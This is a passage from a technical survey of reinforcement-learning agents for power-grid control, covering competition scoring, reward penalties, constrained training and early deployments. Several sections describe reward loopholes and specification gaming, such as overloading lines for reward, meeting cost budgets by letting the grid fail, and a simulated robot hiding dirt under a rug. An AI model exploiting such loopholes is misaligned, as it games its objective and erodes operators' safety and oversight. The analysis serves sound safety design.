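The 2021 design had trouble with sudden attacks. If losing a line brings the grid down within ten minutes, an agent can give a valid warning only by sending it before the attack. In the 2023 Île-de-France contest, agents instead had to raise an alert when they expected that they could not handle a line failure in the next hour. This let them report that the grid was vulnerable without predicting when it would fail.

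According to Artelys, the organisers scored agents on how well they predicted which attacks would make them fail before a human could respond. A perfect agent would never need to raise an alert, and a poor one would raise many.

| Entrant | Total | Operation | Use of renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
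| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

All three totals match weights of 60 per cent for operation, 15 per cent for renewables and 25 per cent for alerts. Artelys won because of its alert score. It was about 2.2 points behind the second-placed team on the other two parts combined, but finished 0.85 points ahead once alerts were included.

Whether agents could game the alert score depends on how it treated unnecessary alerts, and Artelys's account does not give the formula. An alert about a possible line failure is also hard to check, because if no line fails in the next hour, nobody learns whether the agent would have coped. An organiser could find out by copying the simulation at the time of the alert and disconnecting the line in the copy.

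### Could a human take over in time?

Neither contest tested whether a warning helps anyone. The alarm had no effect on the simulated grid, and the agent stayed in control until the end. The scores measure how well an agent predicts its own failures, which a human might be unable to prevent.

Thirty-five minutes is seven steps. An operator who spends 20 minutes studying the problem has three steps left, enough to change three substations under the contest's rules. The operator can also redispatch power stations within their ramp limits. These actions may be enough to fix a single overload in a familiar layout. The job would be much harder after a long series of switching changes like SupremaciaChina's in January, because the operator would first have to understand a layout the agent had created. A warning for the wrong region would use up more of the time.

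Marot and colleagues also point out that when automation works well for long periods, operators stop following the grid closely and may not know what the problem is, or where, when they have to intervene. Frequent alarms might keep them involved, but could also teach them to ignore the agent. The attention budget limits the number of alarms but does not model either effect. It recovers at the same rate whether or not the last alarm was useful, although under the organisers' theory, irrelevant warnings should reduce operators' trust in the agent.

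They conclude that the two best agents were not yet trustworthy enough, mainly because their alarms were too imprecise about time and place. A human might have helped in some cases, such as the attack that defeated Baidu's agent in 2020. Other failures may have been unavoidable, since both of the best agents failed in seven of the 24 weeks in 2021.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by saving the state of the grid at each alarm and giving it to experienced operators, who would have only the remaining time to act. The share of blackouts they prevented would directly measure the value of the warning. A second group could start from the same states with the grid returned to its reference layout, to show how much the agent's switching had made blackouts harder to prevent.

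## Penalties, shaped rewards and constrained training

Masks, checks and expert rules restrict an agent while it runs. Designers can also build limits into training, so that the neural network learns to stay within them. This adds no computing time when the agent runs, but if the agent has learned a limit imperfectly, nothing blocks a bad command.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward for each violation:

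training reward = r − c × (number of violations)

If an agent saves 8 points of redispatching cost by letting a line run at 104 per cent of its limit for one step, and the penalty is 5 points, it gains 3 points overall. Its best policy is therefore to overload the line at every such opportunity.

Raising the penalty deters more violations, but it also deters useful actions that carry a small risk. If the largest gain from any violation is 40 points, a penalty of 41 deters them all. Suppose that a switching action gains 2 points and has a 10 per cent chance of overloading a neighbouring line. The agent takes the action if the penalty is 5, because the expected loss is only 0.5 points, but not if the penalty is 41, which raises the expected loss to 4.1 points. An agent with a very high penalty may therefore do little when the grid needs corrective action.

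### Terms that grow near the limit

A barrier term lowers the reward before a violation occurs. A standard form uses the logarithm of the spare capacity, where ρ is the line's loading and w is a weight:

training reward = r + w × ln(1 − ρ)

With w at 1, this subtracts 0.7 points at 50 per cent loading, 2.3 at 90 per cent and 4.6 at 99 per cent. The deduction becomes infinite at the limit and is undefined above it. Simulated lines can exceed their limits, so grid-control teams use finite versions. According to van der Sar and colleagues, Huawei's agent from late 2020 was trained with a reward of 2 − ρ when the most heavily loaded line was below 95 per cent and 2 − 2ρ otherwise. The reward falls from 1.05 to 0.10 as that line crosses 95 per cent.

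A barrier term can change which policy is best, because the agent may now give up other rewards to stay away from the limit. Potential-based shaping adds guidance without this side effect. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus when the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the potential is −10 times the highest line loading. Ignoring discounting, an agent gains 0.9 points for lowering the loading from 106 to 97 per cent and loses 0.9 if it rises again. If the designer instead gave 0.9 points for each reduction, with no penalty for increases, the agent could collect them repeatedly by overloading and relieving the same line.

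Adding a bonus of exactly γφ(s′) − φ(s) at each step leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential φ depends only on the state. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent cannot change the starting state, so only the final term could affect its choices. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes that term. Otherwise, an agent could gain or lose points depending on the state in which the grid failed.

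Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make an agent respect a limit. If overloading a line for 8 points was the best policy without shaping, it is still the best policy with shaping, and the agent may just find it sooner. Osei (2026) gives a small demonstration outside power grids in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated cleaning robot earned reward when a sensor no longer detected dirt, and it could either carry the dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. With potential-based shaping, the robot learned to cover dirt and delivered none to the bin.

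Osei then added a penalty of 2 points for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, but its recorded cost was still 1, which means it finished the run holding a third piece. The examples of genuine cleaning that made up half of each training batch may also have contributed to the improvement.

### A separate cost with a budget

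In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer keeps violations out of the reward and counts them as a separate cost with a budget d. If J_R is the policy's expected total reward and J_C its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

Training algorithms usually turn this back into a single quantity with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty:

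L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier, where η sets the size of the adjustment:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Suppose an agent has four chances a day to break a limit, worth 12, 8, 6 and 3 points. With a fixed penalty of 5 points per violation, it takes the three chances worth more than 5. With a budget of one violation a day, the multiplier, which acts as the penalty, rises until it passes 8, and only the violation worth 12 points still gains more than it loses. The designer must still choose an acceptable number of violations but no longer has to guess the penalty that produces it.

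The budget limits an average, so a budget of one violation a day allows ten on Monday and none for the next nine days. If the ten are consecutive five-minute overloads of the same line, the line runs too hot for 50 minutes. Meeting the budget on average across training scenarios also doesn't guarantee that any single step is safe, or that the budget will be met in scenarios unlike those in training.

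With a budget of zero, this update raises the multiplier after every violation and never lowers it, because the cost can't be negative. Early in training, when almost every policy fails, the multiplier can grow so large that the reward hardly influences learning.

### What entrants trained on

In 2019, LearningRL's team trained its agent with its own reward, which penalised overloads, and a curriculum of stages of increasing difficulty. The agent first practised on a grid that could not fail, skipping through the scenarios to see more varied conditions, and then trained under the real rules. It ended up relying on only two substations, which Marot and colleagues call a bit restrictive, and they suggest that a more relaxed reward might change this. The curriculum could equally have been responsible, since nobody tested the reward and the curriculum separately.

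An overload penalty can repair the official formula. The reward for a 2020 agent in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues subtracted 50 times each overloaded line's excess loading from the 2019 credit. In the earlier example, pushing one line from 105 to 130 per cent gained 0.32 points of credit by relieving a neighbour. The added term subtracts 12.5 points for the same move.

The 2022 winner's reward also dealt with the free credit for disconnected lines. Before scaling, it was

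e^(−u − 0.5n)

where n is the number of lines out of service. When nothing is overloaded, u is the highest loading minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Otherwise it is the sum of the loadings of all overloaded lines. In the earlier example of two parallel lines at 60 and 20 per cent, disconnecting the smaller one raised the 2019 credit, but here it lowers the reward from 0.90 to 0.61. Disconnecting an overloaded line can still pay, however. A grid with one line at 106 per cent earns 0.35, compared with 0.41 if the agent disconnects that line and no other goes above 90.

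Some teams used the reward to encourage behaviour that the score did not measure. One 2020 agent received points for staying close to the reference layout. A 2024 agent received 4 extra points for every step in which it did nothing. With a reward otherwise like Huawei's, a switching action that lowers the highest loading from 106 to 97 per cent improves the reward by only 0.18 per step, so it takes 22 steps, or nearly two hours, to make up for the lost bonus. The bonus discourages needless wear on equipment, but it could also discourage preventive switching. The reward still strongly favours acting if the overload would otherwise bring down the grid.

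Baidu's winning agent from late 2020 was trained on survival time alone, with no such terms. Van der Sar and colleagues list it as using no training reward, which is consistent with this because the team's evolutionary method did not need a reward at each step. In their retrospective, Marot and colleagues credit this method with getting past a ceiling of about 45 points that other leading teams had also reached. The agent's simulation check also made an overload penalty in training less necessary.

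### Six rewards compared

Van der Sar and colleagues trained the same algorithm on the 14-substation grid five times with each of six rewards. The table shows results in tests without attacks.

| Training reward | Time survived, trained without attacks | Steps with an overload | Time survived, trained with attacks | Steps with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 spare-capacity formula | 87.3% | 0.008% | 57.9% | 0.041% |
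| The same, plus 500 for finishing and −300 for failing | 89.1% | 0.010% | 44.9% | 0.111% |
| 1 for each step survived | 87.8% | 0.009% | 68.7% | 0.033% |
| Huawei's, based on the highest loading | 86.1% | 0.016% | 46.1% | 0.091% |
| Low energy losses | 84.5% | 0.012% | 57.2% | 0.060% |
| 2022 winner's | 86.5% | 0.015% | 74.2% | 0.023% |

The choice of reward made little difference for agents trained without attacks. The largest gap in overloads, 0.008 versus 0.016 per cent, is less than one five-minute step in four weeks. The constant reward contains no information about line loadings, yet agents trained with it had about as few overloads as any others. Because lasting overloads can end the episode, an agent that learns to survive also learns to avoid them. All the agents also had hand-written rules for when to act and when to reconnect lines, which left less for the reward to influence.

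Training with attacks produced larger differences. The two rewards with bonuses and penalties in the hundreds did worst, although one of them had done best without attacks. Agents under attack almost never finish an episode, so they would nearly always have received the penalty instead of the bonus. The agent with Huawei's reward was still improving when training stopped. In tests with attacks, all six agents trained this way survived between 5.5 and 6 per cent of the time.

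The survey also tested a curriculum based on a 2019 entry, apparently LearningRL. The first stage enforced no line limits, the second disconnected lines only after a long and severe overload, and the third used the normal rules. Survival fell sharply when the normal rules began, probably because the agents had practised on a grid where overloads did no harm. When training included no attacks, agents that finished the curriculum completed 81.6 per cent of scenarios, compared with 78.6 per cent for agents trained without it, but had slightly more overloads. When training included attacks, they completed only 20.2 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent, and their share of overloaded steps was more than twice as high, at 0.100 per cent. The curriculum shortened training, by about half in the runs with attacks.

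### Rewarding N-1 security

Every entrant's reward that van der Sar and colleagues discuss depends only on the grid's present state. These rewards may favour spare capacity, but spare capacity does not guarantee that the grid can withstand the loss of a line. For example, two identical parallel lines, each loaded to 60 per cent of capacity, earn substantial credit under the 2019 formula, but if either fails, the other's load rises to 120 per cent.

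A reward for N-1 security has to include the simulated losses. One possible penalty is

Σₖ max(0, ρₖ − 1)

where ρₖ is the highest loading on the grid after losing line k. The two parallel lines would together incur a penalty of 0.4, which the agent could remove by shifting power elsewhere before anything failed. This rewards preparation, whereas an opponent in training also rewards an agent that merely repairs the damage afterwards.

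Computing the penalty takes one extra power-flow calculation per line at every training step, or 186 on the 118-substation grid. A team could reduce this by drawing a few lines at random at each step. Using the same few every time would repeat the weakness of the competition's fixed list. RL2Grid, by Marchesini and colleagues, leaves N-1 security to future work and recommends testing the loss of every line, using an adversary tailored to the agent, or both.

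### Constrained training on the grid

RL2Grid, released in 2025, offers two constraints for agents that control a grid by switching. The first adds a cost when generation falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes isolated, with a budget of zero. The second limits overloads over a month-long episode. At each step, its cost is

the number of overloaded lines + the number of lines the protections have disconnected

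The overload budget appears to be 50, although one caption in the paper swaps the two budgets. A single line overloaded for just over four hours would use up a budget of 50.

This cost also has two open loopholes, though neither has any recorded use. An agent can reduce the cost by concentrating the overload on fewer lines, because two lines at 102 per cent add 2 points per step, while one line at 140 per cent adds 1. It can also avoid cost by disconnecting an overloaded line before the protections do, because only disconnections by the protections count. The ordinary RL2Grid reward has a fixed penalty for disconnected lines, but Marchesini and colleagues describe it as applying only in the unconstrained version.

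The researchers tested the constraints on the 14-substation grid with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and a constrained version of it that uses Lagrange multipliers. Ordinary PPO achieved the 74 per cent survival mentioned earlier. The constrained version controlled the grid poorly and still often exceeded its budgets. Its overloads were more severe than the unconstrained agents', which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of learning the task at all under the constraints.

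The multi-agent successor, MARL2Grid-TR, was presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It has the same two kinds of constraint, with costs shared by all the agents. Marchesini and colleagues tested single agents and groups of agents on two years of data. The groups used MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO.

| Training | Time survived, group of agents | Time survived, single agent |
|---|---|---|
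| No constraint | 79% | 38% |
| No lost supply or isolated areas | 19% | 4% |
| Limited overloads | 4% | 1% |

An agent that did nothing survived 18 per cent of the time. The best constrained group did only slightly better, and tended to settle on a single change of grid layout that increased spare capacity. The study nevertheless calls the constraint results promising, because the constraint costs compared well with their budgets.

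Low total costs mean little when the grid fails so early. A group that survives 4 per cent of a four-week episode runs for about 27 hours. If the budget is 50, it allows one overloaded line every 161 steps over a full episode, but one every six or seven steps over 27 hours. An agent can therefore meet the budget by letting the grid fail before the costs add up. The results don't establish that any agent learned to do this, since the constrained agents may simply have learned badly. Adding a cost for every step left in the episode after a failure would close this loophole, and publishing the cost per step survived would make the results easier to interpret.

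The reward's terms also need weights, which vary between related studies. The unconstrained reward in both benchmarks combines survival, line loading and operating cost. RL2Grid weighted survival a third as much as line loading for its topology agents, while MARL2Grid-TR weighted the two equally. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini gave survival twice the weight of line loading. The researchers chose these weights by trying several values, so the weights do not represent an operator's judgement of how much an overload matters.

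The overload formula printed for MARL2Grid-TR adds to the reward when a line exceeds its limit. The accompanying text calls the term a penalty, so the sign is probably a misprint. If the software contained the same error, it would reward agents for overloading lines.

Marzari and colleagues report better results from restarting some training episodes in states where the agent had acted unsafely, and doing so less often as training goes on. They tested the method on a six-substation grid, where agents adjusted power stations' output and incurred a cost when a line exceeded 95 per cent of its capacity. Adding the method to two constrained algorithms gave the best balance of reward and cost. Constrained agents may therefore fail partly because they get too little practice at recovering from danger. The result may not carry over to switching, because the grid was very small and the commands were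 continuous.

### Voltage control and the shape of the penalty

The effect of a penalty's shape is clearer in research on local distribution networks. Solar panels can push the voltage in these networks above the permitted range, which is usually within 5 per cent of the nominal value. The inverters that connect the panels to the grid can correct this with reactive power, which helps regulate voltage but delivers no usable energy, and producing it increases the network's losses.

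Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, built a benchmark with between 6 and 38 agents, each controlling one inverter. All the agents share the reward

r = −(average voltage penalty) − α × (average reactive power)

The researchers compared three shapes for the voltage penalty. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the deviation from nominal voltage, and the L2 penalty grows with the square of that deviation. The third, which they call the bowl, is shallow near nominal voltage and steep outside the permitted range.

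Suppose an agent can bring the voltage 1 per cent closer to nominal by producing reactive power that lowers its reward by 0.002.

| Change in voltage, relative to nominal | Gain with L1 | Gain with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1.01 to 1.00, already within the limit | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| From 1.06 to 1.05, back to the limit | 0.0100 | 0.0011 |

With L1, the agent makes both corrections, although the first is unnecessary and wastes power. With L2, it makes neither and leaves the second voltage outside the permitted range. The bowl should make only the second correction worthwhile.

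Wang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the choice of shape matters, but the bowl is not always best. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) reports that L1 performed best in most of its experiments on the same benchmark. The steady pull towards nominal voltage may make L1 easier to learn from, though it also uses more reactive power. The weight α also affects this trade-off. The recommended value is 0.01 for the 141-node network and 0.1 for the 322-node one, so agents on the smaller network are penalised much less for waste.

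Wang and colleagues use optimal power flow as their benchmark for the best achievable control. This calculation minimises losses and requires every solution to keep voltages within the allowed range, so it needs no penalty for violations. However, it requires an accurate model of the network and is too slow to follow rapid changes in solar output.

An agent trained with a penalty can still violate a constraint if it gains enough by doing so or has not finished learning, as in the study of flexible energy resources described earlier. Wang and colleagues chose voltage control partly because it tolerates some error and its failures have less severe consequences. Penalties suit voltage limits better than the thermal limits of transmission lines, where a single long overload can start a cascade.

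## From competition to physical equipment

No published account describes an L2RPN agent controlling a real transmission grid. In their 2021 paper on trust, Marot and colleagues expected operators to stay in charge "for the foreseeable future", and most of the software that has since reached control rooms only gives advice. Automatic control has gone furthest in balancing and voltage control, which are separate from the switching that L2RPN agents learn.

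### Live control, advice and trials

| Operator or project | Task | Method | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swissgrid, Switzerland | Activating balancing power | AI tool of unspecified type | Live control since 2025, with operators supervising |
| State Grid, Jiangsu, China | Voltage and energy losses around one city | Reinforcement learning | Proposals from live data since 2019; small live pilot under way in 2020 |
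| Provincial control centre, East China | Voltage, losses and line flows | Reinforcement learning | Tests on top of existing automatic control |
| TenneT, Netherlands | Substation layouts for the next day | Search and optimisation | Advice |
| ISO New England, United States | Voltage | Reinforcement learning | Offline trial |
| AI4REALNET, Europe | Congestion | Reinforcement learning and an operator interface | Project testing |

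The clearest case of live control comes from Swissgrid, Switzerland's transmission operator. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes the Optimizer, a tool that activates reserve power to correct imbalances between generation and consumption. At first it gave recommendations, which operators seldom used. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase usage, then turned the tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. Operators still check its results regularly.

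Steiner doesn't identify the method as reinforcement learning and gives no figures for savings, errors or overrides. The usage rate is weak evidence of quality because interns can raise it whether or not the tool's advice is good.

The most detailed results for a learned agent come from China. In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe an agent they installed in State Grid's Jiangsu control centre in November 2019. Every five minutes, it reads a snapshot of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang and proposes voltage settings for 12 generators. The settings are meant to keep voltages between 97 and 107 per cent of nominal while reducing energy losses.

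The team collected 7,249 snapshots over six weeks. The agent proposed valid settings for 99.41 per cent of them and lowered losses by an average of 3.6 per cent. Voltages started out of range in 1,019 snapshots, and the agent completely corrected 1,014 and improved the other five. But a power-flow program calculated these effects, and the paper does not report that anyone sent the settings to the generators. A pilot project to let learned agents directly switch voltage-control equipment in one small zone was still under way.

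The success rate may also leave out some of the hardest moments. Six weeks of five-minute snapshots should come to about 12,100, so 40 per cent are missing, and the paper does not explain why. The team trained only on snapshots for which the power-flow calculation found a solution. That calculation can fail because the data are bad or because the grid is close to collapse.

The separate test set has another weakness. The team made extra copies of the snapshots and shuffled everything before setting aside 20 per cent for testing. As described, this would leave most test snapshots with an identical copy in the training data.

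*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) applies the same learning algorithm to a province in East China. One agent adjusted 150 generators to keep five important transmission corridors below 90 per cent of their limits. It needed at most three rounds of adjustment and changed output by no more than 5 per cent. The control centre already ran automatic voltage control around the clock, and the researchers added the agent's commands on top of it.

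European projects have so far kept learned agents in an advisory role. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts AI4REALNET's software, describes the project's agents and displays as a way to extend operators' judgement, not replace it. In February 2026, AI4REALNET was still testing its code within the project and planned to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE that April (AI4REALNET, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time.

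### A loophole in the Jiangsu reward

The training reward printed by Diao and colleagues has a gap that would matter more if the agent controlled equipment. While any voltage is out of range, the reward ignores energy losses and subtracts a small penalty for each such voltage V, measured as a fraction of nominal:

(V − 1.07) × (V − 0.97) ÷ 100

Once all voltages and line flows are within their limits, the reward depends only on losses.

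| Result of the agent's command | Reward |
|---|---|
| One voltage stays at 108 per cent | −0.00001 |
| All voltages in range, losses 1 per cent lower | 60 |
| All voltages in range, losses 1 per cent higher | −1.5 |
| All voltages in range, losses 2 per cent higher | −100 |

The agent gets the most reward when it both corrects the voltage and lowers losses, which it could usually do. If the only available correction raises losses, it gets more reward by leaving the voltage out of range.

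This is an open loophole with no recorded use. The agent left five snapshots partly uncorrected, but the paper doesn't give the cause. The team could close the loophole by scoring every result with a violation below every result without one.

### Where operators preferred optimisation

TenneT's GridOptions tool tackles nearly the same problem as L2RPN without a learned agent. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine controllable substations in a congested part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Its full calculation has four stages:

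1. Calculate the line flows for every permitted layout at every time step of the next day, including what would happen after each outage.
2. Keep the layouts that stay within their limits for longest.
3. Link these layouts into plans for the whole day and search for the best plans under many different weightings of the objectives.
4. Select 20 to 30 varied plans and recalculate them in the commercial simulator that the operators already use.

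The search resembles the L2RPN organisers' 2019 oracle, but it relies on forecasts, and three of its five objectives favour plans with fewer changes and simpler layouts.

The problem is small enough to search exhaustively. The tool may split at most three of the nine substations, which gives 130 combinations before counting the ways to arrange each substation. Operators plan the evening before and can wait about an hour for an answer. The search needs no training and considers every permitted layout, although poorly chosen objectives can still lead to a poor layout. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed up later versions and do not compare the two approaches directly.

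Even this search was too slow for daily use, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans every evening. In the first deployment, TenneT therefore ran only the final recalculation each day, on a fixed shortlist of plans. Its staff can update the list about once a month, after reviewing new plans with the operators. Simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. Like the competition teams' action lists, the shortlist may omit rarely needed remedies.

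Other operators have made similar choices. Britain's system operator surveyed the field in NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* and found partly developed tools at 13 operators, all of them still in test environments or limited control-room support. The mature method is to search with DC power flow, the simplified calculation, and then check the result with the full AC one. Only a handful of operators were trying machine learning. NESO credits learned methods with very fast answers once trained, but lists several weaknesses:

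- They are fragile when the network changes.
- They are less accurate on unfamiliar data and vulnerable to disturbed inputs.
- Operators have difficulty interpreting their decisions.

Conventional tools can already save a lot of money. NESO cites a commercial advisory tool in North America that saved $100 million in congestion costs, and estimates that planning two or three switching actions together, instead of one, could save Britain up to £75 million a year. A learned agent therefore has to outperform a working optimiser, a higher standard than L2RPN's do-nothing baseline.

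### Data-centre cooling

Learned control of physical equipment has a longer public record in data-centre cooling. Google and DeepMind reported in 2016 that recommendations from neural networks, which operators carried out themselves, had cut cooling energy by up to 40 per cent. In 2018 the companies announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, with average savings of about 30 per cent. DeepMind later reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from reinforcement learning in live trials at two other sites.

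The 2018 system also worked in five-minute steps. It read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and discarded any setting whose predicted effect was too uncertain. It then checked the chosen settings against safety limits written by the data-centre operators, and the local control system checked them again before applying them. Google also kept the software within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for more safety.

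Operators could end AI control at any time, and the site would return to its conventional rules. This fallback is easier to provide for cooling than for a grid, because a cooling system can return to its usual temperature settings and a building takes time to heat up. A grid agent may leave operators with a layout they have never seen, minutes before an overloaded line disconnects. A line failure can also cascade across a region, while a cooling failure stays within one site.

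The cooling results therefore support using limits, independent checks and a tested fallback to conventional control, but they are weak evidence that an agent could switch a transmission grid safely.

### What changes outside the simulator

**Measurements can be wrong.** Suppose a meter freezes at 80 per cent of a line's limit while the actual loading rises to 110 per cent. The agent does not detect the overload, and neither does a safety check that uses the same reading. Other meters may reveal the fault. If readings show 300 megawatts flowing into a substation and only 250 flowing out, at least one of them is wrong. The East China study stresses that input quality must be checked before the agent acts, because the agent responds within a fraction of a second.

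*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) uses simulations to compare controllers that receive a model's forecast of demand, an estimate corrected with measurements, or the true values. This comparison helps measure the harm from inaccurate demand information, because it shows whether a controller does badly only with the forecast or even with the true values, which would indicate a problem with the controller itself.

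**The grid differs from the model, and it changes.** In an offline trial with ISO New England, Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained agents on faulty grid models and tested them on correct ones (*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, 2024). In the harshest case, every line's impedance was wrong by a random amount of up to 20 per cent. The agents still corrected voltages well on a 200-node test grid, but energy losses rose somewhat.

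The researchers then tested an agent on a detailed model of New England's grid, using ten combinations of one or two outages that it had not encountered in training. It corrected the voltages in a single step every time. This is encouraging, but voltage control is more forgiving than switching, and the tests did not include frozen or missing readings. In the related test on familiar outages, the agent received the highest score only when the outage had already removed the voltage problem, so those cases don't measure its skill.

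Equipment wears out with use, and Marchesini and colleagues note in RL2Grid that engineers still debate how often each component can be switched safely. To reduce wear, Shi and colleagues gave the agent a bonus ε for every device it left alone. Without the bonus, the agent moved all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. Larger bonuses led to fewer movements.

The bonus applies whether or not the voltages end up in range, so it must not be too large. Suppose a correction gains 170 points and requires moving all 17 transformers. If ε is above 10, the agent earns more by leaving the voltages wrong. The study reports no such behaviour at the values it tested.

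**A real grid cannot be reset like a simulator.** Each round of training for Baidu's competition agent used 10,000 episodes. Even if each episode covered only one day, a real grid would need 27 years to provide as much experience. Failed attempts in a simulator also do no physical damage. The East China agent sometimes needed four rounds of adjustment to clear all overloads in the province. If an operator sent each round to the power stations separately, the grid would have to pass safely through every intermediate state.

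Plans with several switching actions have a similar problem. NESO warns that operators must carry out the whole set, because the benefit was calculated for all the actions together. If one circuit breaker fails to open, the grid may be in a worse state than before the first action.

**Serious failures are rare.** An agent that causes serious failures at random, averaging one a year, has a 37 per cent chance of completing a one-year trial without one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in ten years, an operator would need about 30 years without a failure. Live trials alone cannot provide this evidence, so operators also need to test the agent in simulated emergencies, and the reliability of those results depends on the quality of the simulator.

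**The agent and its check can share an error.** The East China team used the same commercial control-room software to train its agents and to verify their commands. If the software records a line's limit as 1,000 amperes when the true limit is 900, the agent learns that 950 is acceptable, and the check approves it. An independent measurement, such as a sensor on the line that detects sagging or overheating, could reveal the error, but running the same check more often would not.

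According to the East China study, its trained agents can act without an accurate live model. But the study's design checks each command with a live power-flow calculation before anyone carries it out, so the complete system still needs that model.

### Legal and reliability requirements

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists some of these systems as high-risk, namely those that serve as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

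These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list.

It isn't obvious which grid agents count as safety components. The Act's explanatory text describes safety components as those that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. An agent that prevents dangerous overloads seems closer to this description than one that only reduces energy losses, but many agents do both. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, and the provider of an advisory tool might claim this exemption.

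In North America, NERC's mandatory reliability standards bind the grid operator, whatever software it uses. Certified staff must run the control room, and a transmission operator must ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. An agent working in five-minute steps could make six decisions between assessments, so an operator that only met this minimum would not be supervising the agent closely.

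Record-keeping may be the most immediate obstacle. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and sees a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

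### Tests before an agent gets control

**A second simulator.** GridOptions searches for plans with the fast DC calculation, then recalculates the chosen ones in the operators' own AC simulator. According to NESO, the DC results are usually within 1 or 2 per cent of the AC results, but the error can reach about 25 per cent. With an error that large, a line predicted at 90 per cent of its limit could really be at 112 per cent. The recalculation can't catch such errors if both simulators start from the same wrong data. Viebahn and colleagues also recommend checking plans afterwards against real-time snapshots, because the forecasts behind them are usually flawed.

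*Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2023) describes a test bench that connects physical devices to a simulated low-voltage network. A learned agent controls a real converter, the device that links equipment such as solar panels to the grid. This exposes the agent to real hardware without putting customers at risk. This method suits individual devices better than a national grid, most of which would still have to be simulated.

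In a shadow run, the agent receives live data and proposes commands, but nobody carries them out. The Jiangsu results came from a similar setup, in which the agent worked from live snapshots and a program calculated the effects. Shadow running tests data connections, response times and the handling of unusual inputs with little risk.

Its main limitation is that every new snapshot reflects what the human operators did. If the agent proposes splitting a substation at noon and the operators don't split it, the agent starts from their layout again at 12:05. It never faces the consequences of its own decisions, so drift like the Lebron James agent's would not appear. Operators can reduce this limitation by copying the grid's state into a simulator each morning and letting the agent run the copy for the rest of the day.

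A useful log of violations and corrections would record the agent's input, its requested command, any change made by a safety layer, and the command that reached the equipment. With all four, an operator could tell a safe agent from one that depends on constant correction. The log would also show requests like those that Grid2Op trims without marking. Neither Chinese study reports how often its check rejected a command on live data.

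AI4REALNET has defined a test protocol with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The protocol uses programs that imitate equipment failures and cyberattacks, and also measures operators' workload and trust. With so many measures, a single total could again hide a serious weakness on one behind good results on others. Operators would do better to set a minimum for each safety measure and rank only the agents that meet every minimum.

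**Staged authority.** Swissgrid moved from recommendations to automatic activation, and State Grid's pilot confined direct control to a small zone. NESO recommends a slower path for its optimisation tool. A first version for thermal limits would reach the control room by March 2028 with a dedicated support team, and the complete tool would follow in April 2036. Each stage limits the damage a new fault can do if the operator decides in advance which results would justify moving to the next stage and which would require returning the agent to the previous one. None of the three accounts includes such thresholds.

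**Repeated testing.** VSL, the Dutch national measurement institute, argues that a single round of software verification is not enough for AI in grid operation. Every update can change how a learned agent behaves. Diao and colleagues updated their agent twice a week, and the East China study recommends daily updates. At those rates, the operator would have replaced the tested version many times by the end of a month-long shadow run. The operator can update the agent less often, or run a fixed set of difficult cases after every update and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.
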